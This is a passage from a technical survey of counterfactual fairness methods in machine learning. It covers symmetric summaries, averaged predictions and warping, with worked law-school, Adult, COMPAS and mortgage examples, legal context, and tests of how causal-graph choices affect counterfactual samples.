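Their theorem states that any predictor with R as its only input is counterfactually fair, whatever its weights. The proof starts from a fixed u and the set of records it produces, one for each value of A. Intervening on A changes which record is the real one but not the set. R is a symmetric function of the set, so the intervention leaves R unchanged for every u. This still holds after averaging over the posterior of u, because the posterior depends on the person's real record and not on the intervention. Since the result holds for any weights, training needs no fairness penalty or constraint.

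The method also covers path-specific fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. In that case, the predictor takes as input the observed values of the allowed features and a symmetric summary of the others.

If the record determines U, the summary adds no information to u, although Zuo and colleagues present the use of all the features, including descendants of A, as the advantage over FairLearning. In the law school example, the average grade is 3.0 + u_G and the average test score is 33 + 5u_G + u_L. The summary can still make the outcome easier for a simple predictor to learn.

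The simulation with linear predictors illustrates this. One feature, X, depends on A and two background variables, U₁ and U₂, through sines and cosines, and Y equals 0.2X² + 1.2X + 0.2. The true equations were available to every method.

| Method | Mean squared error | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.017 | 1.250 |
| Augmentation | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| Penalty | 0.860 | 0.257 |
| Symmetric summary | 0.474 | 0.000 |
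| Background variables only | 0.787 | 0.000 |

The last two predictors use the same information, but a linear function of U₁ and U₂ cannot fit the curves, while the average of the two values of X already contains the curves.

The augmentation result fits the derivation above. If the copies had carried labels from the true equations, the predictor would have relearned the original rule, with a gap of about 1.25. The much smaller gap and larger error imply that the copies kept the recorded labels. The gap did not reach zero because X does not determine both background variables; when A is 0, U₂ has no effect on X.

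### Averaging the two predictions

Zhou and colleagues leave the training unchanged and correct the output. They train an ordinary predictor φ with A among its inputs, apply it to both records, and weight each prediction by the share of the population with that value of A:

Ŷ = p(a) φ(x, a) + p(ǎ) φ(x̌, ǎ).

The student's prediction is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Starting from the other record swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged, so the result is fair for any φ. The method therefore suits a firm that already has a predictor and does not want to retrain it.

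The weights must depend on the value of A, not on which record is real. Suppose that 20% of students have A = 1, and that the predictions for one such student are 0.1 with A = 1 and 0.6 with A = 0. If the first prediction gets weight 0.2 and the second gets 0.8, the weighted average is 0.5 from either record. If the record treated as real always gets weight 0.8, the average is 0.2 for the student but 0.5 for the counterfactual, which is unfair.

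If φ is the best unconstrained predictor, this average is also the most accurate fair predictor. The theorem assumes that A and U are independent and that the features and A determine U. The proof considers each value u separately. A fair predictor must give both records the same prediction, and the shared prediction with the lowest expected loss is the weighted average of the two expected outcomes.

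The same reasoning gives the minimum price of fairness. For squared error, the most accurate fair predictor exceeds the error of the best unconstrained predictor by

Var(A) × E[ ( μ₁(U) − μ₀(U) )² ].

In the law school example, fairness raises the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. If u_Y has a standard deviation of 0.9, the root mean squared error rises from 0.90 to about 0.93. For yes-or-no outcomes with cross-entropy, the loss rises by the conditional mutual information between A and Y given U, which measures how much A reveals about Y once U is known. No fair method can do better under these assumptions. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.45, so the symmetric summary's error of 0.474 is close to the best a fair predictor can achieve.

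The loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the groups. If only 5% of students had A = 1, the loss would be about 0.012 instead of 0.0625, but our student's prediction would change more, from 0.1 to 0.575. A small overall loss can therefore occur alongside large corrections for a minority.

The averaged prediction, the symmetric summary and FairLearning all estimate the same quantity, the average outcome of people with a given U, but with different accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared them on simulated data with true counterfactuals, using a predictor that averages the outcomes of the most similar training records. All three had a gap of zero. Averaging the predictions gave the lowest error, probably because this method estimates μ₁ and μ₀ separately, so the effect of A does not add noise to the labels it averages.

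Zhou and colleagues then added random errors to the counterfactuals and to U. All three methods became less fair and less accurate. Averaging the predictions remained best when the errors had a mean of zero. When the errors had a small constant bias and little spread, averaging was still the most accurate, but the other two methods were fairer.

Generated records may also look unlike anything in the training data, which can make φ unreliable on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest training φ on the augmented data, with recorded labels, before averaging its predictions. They tested this on law students simulated by an autoencoder fitted to the real survey, so they knew the true counterfactuals and could withhold them from the predictors. Combining augmentation with averaging gave a lower error and a smaller gap than either FairLearning or the symmetric summary. When they mixed each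 method's predictions with those of an unconstrained predictor in varying proportions, the combination had the lowest error at any given gap.

Other recent work adjusts predictions after training. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that noise, such as a neighbour's distraction during one evening's homework, is drawn anew in the counterfactual. Under its causal model, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity among people who share the value of a variable computed from their features and A, so existing methods for demographic parity can enforce it with finite-sample guarantees. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the fairness requirement from single predictions to sets of possible outcomes.

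### Moving everyone into one fair world

The methods described so far either keep the recorded labels or fail when they use model-generated ones. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) change the labels as well as the features. They imagine a world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, and approximate data from that world by what they call warping. Warping takes each variable in causal order, ending with the outcome, and replaces the value for each person in the disadvantaged group with the value at the same rank in the other group's distribution. Training, testing and prediction all use the warped records.

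In the law school example, warping replaces the student's record with the counterfactual sample, labeled 0.6, and leaves the records of students with A = 0 unchanged. Model-generated labels work here because warping replaces the A = 1 records instead of adding to them, so no examples of the biased rule remain. The predictor gives 0.6 to both the student and the counterfactual.

This is 0.25 higher than the prediction from the methods that keep recorded labels. The effect of A is the same for every student in this model, so all predictions rise by 0.25 and the ranking does not change. A school that admits its top 100 applicants would admit the same people either way, but a school that admits everyone above 0.5 would not.

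The direction of warping matters in the same way. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, note that moving the advantaged group instead would remove the effect of A equally well. It would also lower the student's prediction from 0.6 to 0.1.

Bothmann and colleagues illustrated warping on the COMPAS data, assuming that ethnicity affects prior offences, the severity of the charge and reoffending. The predicted risk of non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, while the average for white defendants hardly changed. Individual changes varied widely, and predicted risk rose for 24% of non-white defendants. For one 63-year-old man, warping reduced the number of prior offences from 23 to 15 and the predicted risk from 83% to 30%.

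Much of that drop comes from a change in the predictor. The coefficient on prior offences fell from 0.15 to 0.05, which also reduced the predicted risk for a white woman with 30 prior offences from 94% to 53%, even though warping did not change her record. The warped data follow the pattern among white defendants, for whom prior offences may predict reoffending less strongly. Errors in warping a yes-or-no outcome could also have weakened the relationship.

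Leininger and colleagues argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears when modellers measure accuracy in the fair world. They simulated credit applications in both worlds and trained predictors on the real-world data with increasingly strong penalties for differences between groups. Stronger penalties lowered AUC on real-world test data but raised it on fair-world test data.

They also studied 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of black applicants. The table compares ordinary training with warping and with fairadapt, a similar method that estimates each person's rank with a type of random forest.

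| Training and test data | Group difference in predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Transformed by fairadapt | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| Transformed by warping | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

The three AUCs are almost equal, but only the first measures how well a predictor ranks real lending decisions. The other two use decisions that the method has altered. The rise in AUC under a fairness penalty mainly shows that the two groups have similar outcomes after warping. That would also be true if warping had shuffled people within their group, so the rise doesn't confirm that warping gave individuals the right records.

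The right labels depend on what the prediction is for. Lending decisions may reflect past discrimination by lenders, so there is a good case for correcting labels based on them. If the label were repayment, the lender's losses would depend on what borrowers actually repay, not on what they would have repaid in a fair world. In the law school example, predicting 0.6 for students who actually average 0.1 adds 0.125 to the mean squared error, twice the smallest increase that fairness requires. A school might still prefer 0.6 if it wants to know what a student could achieve without the disadvantage, especially if it plans to remove that disadvantage.

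### Accuracy and fairness on real data

Zuo and colleagues compared five approaches on the Adult data, with sex as A. They generated samples with DCEVAE, the autoencoder that gives each person two codes, and fitted logistic regressions.

| Method | Accuracy | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.8165 | 0.2286 |
| Augmentation | 0.8053 | 0.1847 |
| Penalty | 0.7914 | 0.0821 |
| Symmetric summary | 0.7931 | 0.0163 |
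| Background variables only | 0.7858 | 0 by construction |

Augmentation did little for fairness, as the derivation predicts, because the decoder generated the samples' labels. The decoder also generated both copies of each person. When Zuo and colleagues replaced one copy with the real record, accuracy rose to 0.8141, but the gap also rose, to 0.2085.

The symmetric summary reduced the gap by 93% and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, about two-fifths of the unconstrained predictor's improvement over a constant prediction. About 76% of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, and the unconstrained predictor improves on that by less than six points. Using only the background variables loses more than half of that improvement. With a simpler autoencoder that has a single code, the background variables gave an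 accuracy of 75.96%, no better than the constant prediction, while the symmetric summary reached 79.51%.

Allowing sex to have an effect through education made almost no difference to the symmetric summary, whose accuracy with DCEVAE rose only from 0.7931 to 0.7939.

In the law school data, the task was to predict first-year grades without the influence of sex. The results depended more on the autoencoder.

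| Method | Error, one code | Gap, one code | Error, two codes | Gap, two codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.8664 | 0.1346 | 0.8677 | 0.1344 |
| Augmentation | 0.8893 | 0.2335 | 0.8783 | 0.1759 |
| Penalty | 0.8622 | 0.1035 | 0.8703 | 0.0989 |
| Symmetric summary | 0.8692 | 0.0661 | 0.8687 | 0.1076 |
| Background variables only | 0.8900 | 0 | 0.8781 | 0 |

Augmentation produced a wider gap than training with no constraint. The predictor was learning the decoder's version of the grades, which may exaggerate the effect of sex. With two codes, the penalty produced a slightly smaller gap than the symmetric summary, and their mean squared errors differed by less than the usual variation between runs. With one code, the symmetric summary was clearly fairer than the penalty.

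These comparisons probably understate how much a penalty can reduce the gap, because Zuo and colleagues used a single weight, 0.002, in all their tests on real data. A larger weight would normally reduce the gap further but also lower accuracy somewhat, so a fair comparison would test the symmetric summary against penalties with a range of weights.

### Why a provably fair method still shows a gap

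Under the theorem, the symmetric summary has no gap, but Zuo and colleagues measured gaps of 0.01 to 0.11 on real data. The gap was zero in their simulation, where they knew the true equations, so the training objective is not the cause. The theorem assumes that the real and counterfactual records come from the same u and the same equations, an assumption that an autoencoder satisfies only approximately.

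Suppose an autoencoder keeps only half of each student's distance from the group average, a typical kind of reconstruction error. Our student's grade of 3.0 is 0.2 above the average for A = 1. The code retains 0.1, so the counterfactual grade is 3.2 + 0.1 = 3.3 and the summary is (3.0 + 3.3) / 2 = 3.15. To measure the gap, the method has to run again on the counterfactual record. The grade of 3.3 is 0.1 above the average for A = 0, the code retains 0.05, and the grade with A = 1 becomes 2.85 instead of 3.0. The summary is now (3.3 + 2.85) / 2 = 3.075. The predictor receives different inputs for the two records, so its predictions differ. If the code is drawn at random, the two runs draw different codes, which adds to the mismatch.

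The zeros for the background variables are therefore less impressive than they look. Zuo and colleagues assigned them because the inputs are not descendants of A. If they had inferred the code again from each counterfactual record, this method would also have shown a gap, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' tests with noisy background variables.

The samples may also differ between rows of the tables. For the symmetric summary and the background variables, Zuo and colleagues trained autoencoders without the outcome Y, which is unknown for new people. The other methods used autoencoders that included Y. Small differences between methods could therefore come from the autoencoders.

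For the averaged predictions, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap. If φ changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, and every generated record is within a distance ε of the true counterfactual, the gap is at most Lε. Small errors in the samples therefore add little to the gap when the predictor is smooth. But ε can't be measured on real data, because nobody can observe the true counterfactuals, so the bound can't certify a predictor trained on such data. A gap of zero on the generator's own samples can't certify it either. Suppose a generator consistently put the effect of A on grades at 0.3 instead of 0.4. It would turn 3.0 into 3.3 and 3.3 back into 3.0, so the summary would be 3.15 from both records. The true counterfactual grade of 3.4 would give 3.25.

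## Applying the predictor to new people and testing it

A law school that uses the predictor on new applicants has their grades, their test scores and perhaps A, but not the first-year results it wants to predict. Abduction can therefore use only X and A, which are enough for FairLearning to give an applicant with our student's record the same prediction, 0.35. The methods need different information about each new person.

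| Method | Needs A for a new person? | What the school runs |
|---|---|---|
| Features that A does not influence | No | Predictor |
| Augmentation or penalty | Only if A is an input | Predictor |
| Background variables only | Yes | Abduction, then predictor |
| Symmetric summary | Yes | Full generator, then predictor |
| Averaged predictions | Yes | Full generator, then predictor on both records |
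| Warping | Yes | Warping, then predictor |

Zhou and colleagues use group shares to weight the averaged predictions. If those shares later change, the old weights still give a fair prediction, because any fixed weights do, but the prediction may no longer be the most accurate.

If abduction draws the background variables at random, the same applicant can get different predictions on different runs. Averaging over more draws shrinks the difference, and saving the random seed lets the school reproduce a disputed prediction.

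### When A is missing

The same scores can lead to quite different predictions depending on A. An applicant with G = 3.0 and L = 30 gets a prediction of 0.35 if A = 1. If A = 0, the errors are −0.2 and −5, and the prediction is 0.05. A school that doesn't know A could estimate the probability of each value from the scores and use those probabilities to weight the two predictions. Suppose both errors are normally distributed and u_L has a standard deviation of 4. This applicant then has A = 1 with probability 0.68, and the weighted average is 0.254. The counterfactual record, with G = 3.4 and L = 36, has A = 1 with probability 0.29 and a weighted average of 0.437. Estimating A therefore brings back a gap of 0.18 between the two records, because the estimate depends on scores that A influences.

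The school could instead train with a penalty and keep A out of the inputs. In the red car example, such a predictor could be fair only by ignoring X, but here it can combine two features so that the effects of A cancel. Changing A from 1 to 0 adds 0.4 to the grades and 6 to the test score, so L − 15G stays the same, and any function of it is counterfactually fair. The best linear function of L − 15G explains only about 16% as much of the variation in results as the fair predictor that uses A. With this function, a higher test score also lowers an applicant's prediction, which a school could hardly defend.

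Missing data on A also complicate testing, because measures of counterfactual fairness do not apply directly when demographic information is incomplete (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025).

### What the law allows

Lenders in the United States often may not use A, even when they can collect it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex and from considering either in a credit decision. Mortgage lenders have to collect both for government monitoring, so they have the data to test a predictor for a gap between groups, but they still may not use race as an input.

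The rules around this ban are changing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. Rouzer's account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second suit over the change. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, in which a policy that never mentions race still harms one racial group more than others.

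These changes give lenders less reason to look for proxies, but they do not make it legal to use race as an input, because the Act itself bans discrimination and only Congress can amend it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves more room for training and testing. Article 10(5) lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, process sensitive data on ethnicity, religion or health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The exception could plausibly cover fitting a causal model and training with a fairness penalty. It seems less likely to cover asking every future applicant for their ethnicity and using the answer in the prediction. In November 2025 the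 European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

### From a prediction to a decision

Even with A available, a fair prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, asks whether a bank helps business owners by lending to them when local prejudice makes their businesses more likely to fail. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary predictor and ranking the rest by their fair predictions. But the screening brings back the influence of A. With a cut-off of 0.2, our student would fail with an ordinary prediction of 0.1, while the student's counterfactual would pass with 0.6. Silva also suggests spreading the cost of failure, for example through public or charitable funds that cover part of the risk.

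### Measuring the gap

The basic test measures the prediction gap and the predictor's error on people outside the training data. To compare two methods, Kher and colleagues train each with several penalty weights, plot accuracy against the fairness measure, and compare the areas under the curves.

Testers should report the largest differences as well as the average, because an average can hide a few very large ones, as it would have in Karvanen and colleagues' credit simulation. If the prediction leads to a yes-or-no decision, they can also count the people for whom the decision would change. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes such a measure, called the Unfairness Score.

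Computing the gap separately for each value of A helps check the generator. If A is independent of the background variables, both groups should have the same average gap, because they contain the same mix of pairs with the original and counterfactual swapped. A clear difference suggests that the generator handles the change from 0 to 1 differently from the change from 1 to 0. The gap can differ across groups defined by another trait even when the generator is accurate. When A is race, for example, a small overall gap may hide a large one among women.

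When abduction returns several possible values of U, each person has a distribution of predictions under each value of A. Suppose an applicant's prediction is 0.35 for every draw with A = 1, but with A = 0 it is 0.05 for half the draws and 0.65 for the other half. The two distributions have the same mean but are very different. Kher and colleagues make the same point with two normal distributions that have equal means and unequal spreads. They measure the difference with the squared MMD, which, for the kind of similarity function they use, is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

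Comparing distributions can also miss an effect of A on individual predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) gives an example in which A is height and U is charm, which a person has or lacks with equal probability. The predictor forecasts success for charming short people and for charmless tall ones. At either height, everyone has a 50% chance of a favourable prediction, so the predictor satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness. Yet if charm is held fixed, changing a person's height reverses the prediction. The prediction gap, which compares predictions for the same draw of U, is therefore 1, the largest possible value.

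### Simulated people with known counterfactuals

On real data, all these measures rely on generated counterfactuals, but a simulation can provide the true ones. For the simulated car insurance data, for example, Kher and colleagues note that solving a system of linear equations gives the exact distribution of each driver's background variables.

Such a test is easier to pass the more closely the method's assumptions match the simulation. Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method would obviously do well on data that obey its own assumptions. They replied that researchers usually assess causal methods this way, to learn how a method behaves on a limited sample when its assumptions hold. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't show what happens when the assumptions fail. A harder test would simulate data that violate the fitted model's assumptions, for example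 by letting the effect of A vary from person to person and then fitting an additive model.

### Testing with the model that made the samples

Testing the predictor with the same generator that produced its training samples can miss a gap, because the test repeats any errors in the generator. Suppose the school wrongly assumes that A affects neither grades nor test scores. Its counterfactual samples are then the real records with A flipped, and a predictor that leaves A out gives both records the same prediction. If the school tests this predictor on new applicants with the same generator, it finds a gap of zero. Under the true equations, a regression of the later result on G and L alone has a gap of 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the unconstrained predictor.

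The zero confirms that training did what the school asked, but it isn't evidence that the causal model is correct. Testing on new people doesn't provide that evidence either, because the generator's counterfactuals for them contain the same error. A second generator with a different design might reveal fitting errors, but not an error in the causal graph if both generators use the same one.

Real data can sometimes contradict the causal model even without counterfactuals. If A affected neither score and shared no causes with them, the predictions would have the same distribution in both groups, but the average prediction differs by 0.36 between them.

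Rosenblatt and Witter ran a check of this kind on the real law school data, using their own versions of Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 and Level 3 predictors. Both predictors must have a measured gap of zero because their only inputs are inferred background variables. Rosenblatt and Witter divided the students into four groups by race and sex, ranked all the predictions together, and tested whether some groups ranked higher than others. They found no significant difference between groups for Level 2 (p = 0.95), but a significant one for Level 3 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Level 3's error terms for GPA and LSAT also differed significantly between groups.

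The Level 3 model assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex, so these results count against the model. Regression removes differences in averages, but the shape of the distribution can still vary between groups. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that data could refute the independence implied by their assumptions. Passing the check is much weaker evidence for a model, because many wrong causal models would pass it.

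### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The check works because counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when A is independent of the background variables. The argument has four steps:

P( Ŷ = y | A = a )
= P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a )
= P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a )
= P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a′ )
= P( Ŷ = y | A = a′ ).

Setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, which gives the first and last equalities. The second is the definition of counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone with A = a. The third holds because the predictions people would receive under a′ are independent of their actual value of A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley example without hidden common causes.

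Kusner and colleagues state a more cautious lemma. It assumes that the record determines every background variable the predictor uses, and that any observed inputs are independent of A once those variables are known. The first condition matters because FairLearning reports an average over the possible values of U. Suppose knowledge has a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, and a test measures it exactly in the first group but adds noise with the same standard deviation in the second. The estimates of knowledge then have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, because noise pulls each estimate towards the mean. A school that admits everyone with an estimate above 1 would admit 16% of the first group and 8% of the second.

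Most of the dispute is about whether demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They define the background variable as the original prediction, which parity makes independent of A. The modified predictor returns this variable, so changing A doesn't change its output. They conclude that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

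Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that calling a number a background variable does not give it a causal meaning. Silva's counterexample is easy to apply to the law school grades. Standardise each grade within the student's group:

Ŷ = (G − mean of group A) / (standard deviation of group A).

If grades are normally distributed, parity holds, because the predictions have a standard normal distribution in both groups. Our student has a grade of 3.0 in a group with mean 2.8 and standard deviation 0.5, so the prediction is 0.4. The prediction for the same student with A = 0 depends on ρ, the correlation between people's grades under one value of A and their grades under the other. Given the student's real grade, this counterfactual prediction has mean 0.4ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). It is certain to be 0.4 only if ρ = 1. If ρ = −1, changing A reverses everyone's rank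 and the prediction becomes −0.4. We can't estimate ρ from any data, because nobody has grades under both values of A.

Both results are correct, but they concern different claims. Rosenblatt and Witter explicitly let the modeller choose a causal model to suit the predictor, while Silva holds the model fixed, as the definition does. Silva's reading is more useful, because if modellers could choose the model this way, any predictor with parity could meet the fairness requirement, and the requirement would add nothing to parity.

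Counterfactual fairness thus implies parity if A is independent of all the background variables and the requirement covers every effect of A. It does not imply parity if the modeller allows some effects, such as the one through department choice at Berkeley. The converse needs stronger assumptions. With a single continuous feature, parity implies counterfactual fairness if people keep their rank when A changes and the prediction rises with the feature in both groups, because parity then makes the prediction depend only on rank.

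When the effect of A is the same for everyone, a simple method may do as well as a causal generator. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmarks rescales ordinary predictions so that each group's average and spread match those of the whole population. This changes both our student's prediction of 0.1 and the counterfactual's 0.6 to 0.37. The method still needs A for every new person, and it would fail in the interview example, where assertiveness raises men's ratings and lowers women's. Rescaling would equalise the two groups' averages and spreads, but changing an assertive man's sex would still turn a high prediction into a low one.

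### When A is not like a randomised treatment

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) questions the independence assumption, focusing on a condition it implies called ignorability. Ignorability requires that the features people would have under a given value of A be unrelated to the value they actually have. A randomised trial ensures this by assigning treatments by chance. Among law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same range of grades and scores as the women who applied. This might not hold, because some of those men might never have applied if they had been born female.

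Another of their examples is a disability that halves the time a student can study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is standard normal in both groups, the test score is U − A, where A = 1 for disabled people and 0 for others, and only people who score at least 1 apply. The average U is then 1.525 among applicants without the disability and 2.373 among those with it. A truly counterfactually fair predictor whose output rises with U therefore gives disabled applicants higher predictions on average, which violates parity.

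A model fitted only to applicants underestimates the effect of the disability. Applicants without the disability score 1.525 on average and those with it score 1.373, so the model estimates the effect as 0.15 instead of 1. It treats the average disabled applicant, who is exceptional, like the average applicant without the disability.

Silva objects that counterfactual fairness does recognise such people, because a disabled applicant gets at least as high a prediction as someone else with the same score. That is true even in this example, but the correction is 0.15 points when it should be 1. Silva takes the counterfactual scores as given, whereas Fawkes and colleagues criticise the models that produce them.

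Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the general population and prove that all truly fair predictors satisfy parity if and only if ignorability also holds among the people in the dataset. If it fails in the dataset, a standard model still produces parity in the data it fits, but without any causal guarantee. A difference between groups then does not prove that a predictor is unfair.

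### Software for testing

*CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan) presents an open-source Python package from Amazon for measuring causal fairness. To test counterfactual fairness, the user supplies the data and a causal graph, which the package does not learn from the data. The package fits a structural causal model, generates samples under each person's observed and altered value of A, and compares the predictions. It can also divide differences between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Testing one person takes about ten seconds, or one second with parallel computing, so testing the whole Adult dataset would take more than 13 hours even at the faster speed.

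One published example shows why users should check the output. Mahajan trained a predictor of law students' grades that used race as an input. Its predictions were 0.978 higher on average for white students than for black students, but the package gave a counterfactual fairness score of only 0.001. Mahajan concludes that the predictor is counterfactually fair and that fairness can differ between individuals and groups.

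The graph in this example has no common causes of race and the scores. Under the usual assumption that race is independent of the background variables, a counterfactually fair predictor would satisfy parity. Under the same assumption, changing black students' race should raise this predictor's predictions for them by about 0.98 on average, so it cannot be counterfactually fair if the causal model fits the data. A user can catch such errors by comparing the average change in predictions within one group with the difference in average predictions between the groups.

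## How a different graph changes the samples

The student with A = 1, G = 3.0 and L = 30 has the counterfactual sample G = 3.4, L = 36 under a causal graph in which A affects both grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores. A colleague at the law school could draw another graph, fit it to data on the same past students and get a different sample.

The table compares five sets of assumptions. The last column shows the average of the predictions for the real record and the sample. All five sets use the same equation for Y, so these averages differ only because the samples differ.

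| Assumption | G | L | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A affects both scores, and grades affect the test score | 3.4 | 36 | 0.35 |
| A affects both scores, which share hidden causes but do not affect each other | 3.4 | 36 | 0.35 |
| A affects the test score only through grades | 3.4 | 32.55 | 0.30 |
| First graph, with the effect of A on grades accepted as fair | 3.0 | 34 | 0.26 |
| First graph, with half of the direct link between A and L due to a hidden common cause | 3.4 | 34 | 0.32 |

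In the second row, the school regresses the test score on A alone and gets L = 36 − 6A. The student's score of 30 is the average for A = 1, so the counterfactual score is the average for A = 0, which is 36.

In the third row, the school regresses the test score on grades alone. Students with A = 1 have lower grades and also lose four test points directly. The regression attributes part of that loss to their grades, so the slope is 6.38 instead of 5. Raising the grade by 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 × 6.38 = 2.55 points.

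The fourth row keeps the original graph but changes the judgement about which effects to remove. The grade stays at 3.0, so the test score rises only by the four points from the direct effect. In the last row, A itself causes only two of those four points, and adding the two that come through grades gives a test score of 34.

A school that admits everyone with a prediction above 0.31 would accept this student under three of the five assumptions. If the first graph is correct but the school uses the third, its predictor is also unfair, because it gives the real student 0.30 and the true counterfactual 0.40. A test with the school's own samples would show no gap.

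### Why the arrows between the scores do not matter

The first two rows agree because of a general property of linear additive models. Put all the scores that A may affect into a vector X and write their equations together as

X = c + bA + BX + r.

Here c contains the constants, b the direct effects of A, B the effects of the scores on each other and r the errors. The graph has no loops, so I − B has an inverse, where I is the identity matrix. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of people with A = 1 and A = 0, and suppose that the errors average zero in both groups. Averaging the equation within each group and subtracting gives

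m₁ − m₀ = b + B(m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = (I − B)⁻¹b.

To compute a counterfactual sample x̌, we keep r and change A from a to a′. Subtracting the equation for the real record x from the one for x̌ gives

x̌ − x = b(a′ − a) + B(x̌ − x), so x̌ = x + (I − B)⁻¹b(a′ − a).

Substituting the first result into the second gives

x̌ = x + (m₁ − m₀)(a′ − a).

B no longer appears in the formula, so the sample is the real record plus or minus the difference between the group averages, whatever arrows the modeller draws among the scores. In the law school data, these differences are 0.4 grade points and 6 test points.

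The total causal effect of A is the vector (I − B)⁻¹b. Cai and Kuroki (2012) derive the same expression in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models* and show that setting a treatment to a chosen value shifts the average response by the total effect times the change in the treatment.

If a score has an arrow from A, its regression includes both A and a constant, so least squares makes the errors average zero in both groups. This holds even if the coefficients in B are wrong, because b adjusts to compensate. That is why the unrecorded ability in the worked example could change the estimated coefficients from −4 and 5 to −3.2 and 7 without changing the sample.

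Reversing the arrow between the scores has no effect either. If u_L has a standard deviation of 4, regressing grades on A and the test score gives coefficients of about −0.06 for A and 0.056 for the test score. Changing A from 1 to 0 then raises the grade by 0.06 directly and by 0.056 × 6 = 0.34 through the test score, for the same total of 0.4.

The argument so far uses only arithmetic on the fitted equations. The samples are causally correct if, in addition, nothing causes A and A shares no hidden cause with the scores, because then the whole difference between the groups is an effect of A.

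### What breaks the result

A missing arrow from A can stop the errors from averaging zero in each group. In the third row of the table, the test score's errors average −1.72 for students with A = 1 and +1.72 for the others. The difference, 3.45, is how far the counterfactual score of 32.55 falls short of 36. An unnecessary arrow does much less harm, because its estimated coefficient will be close to zero in a large sample. If A has no causes and the modeller is unsure whether it affects a score, drawing the arrow is therefore safer.

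That advice fails when A and the score share a cause, or when both influence who enters the dataset. In data on employed people, sex and age may be associated without either causing the other, and an arrow from sex to age would make the method change people's ages. If the modeller has recorded the common causes, comparing people with the same values of those causes removes the problem. Cai and Kuroki describe the usual rule for choosing these variables, the back-door criterion. None of them may be a descendant of A, and together they must block every non-causal path between A and the score.

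The result also fails when effects are nonlinear, because the total effect then varies between people. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (2017) notes that in a linear model the total effect does not depend on the starting point. Suppose instead that the test score rises with the square of the grade. Raising one student's grade from 2.0 to 2.4 adds 1.76 to the square, while raising another's from 3.6 to 4.0 adds 3.04. A graph with an arrow from grades to test scores would therefore give the second student a larger correction, whereas an additive model without that arrow would give both students the same correction.

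Interactions can make the samples depend on the order of the scores, even when every graph fits perfectly. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) computes samples by preserving ranks. Like warping, its method takes the variables in causal order. For each variable, it compares ranks among people with matching values of that variable's causes. The resulting map is unique only for a chosen order.

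Suppose an extra grade point adds 5 test points for students with A = 1 but 10 for students with A = 0, while the averages stay the same and the errors are normal. If grades affect test scores, our student moves to G = 3.4. The expected test score at that grade is 36 + 10 × 0.2 = 38, and the student remains one point below it, at 37. If test scores affect grades, the student's score moves from 30, the average for A = 1, to 36, the average for A = 0. The student's original grade is 0.2 above what is expected for their score, but grades vary less among students with A = 0 and the same score, so the equivalent grade is only 0.15 above the expected one, or 3.35. The data cannot show whether (3.4, 37) or (3.35, 36) is correct, although here the choice changes the prediction by only about 0.02.

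A method could instead transform all the scores at once, ignoring the graph among them. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) warns that this may distort the relationships between causes and effects, and updates one variable at a time. This preserves the relationships in the assumed graph, so the benefit depends on how accurate that graph is.

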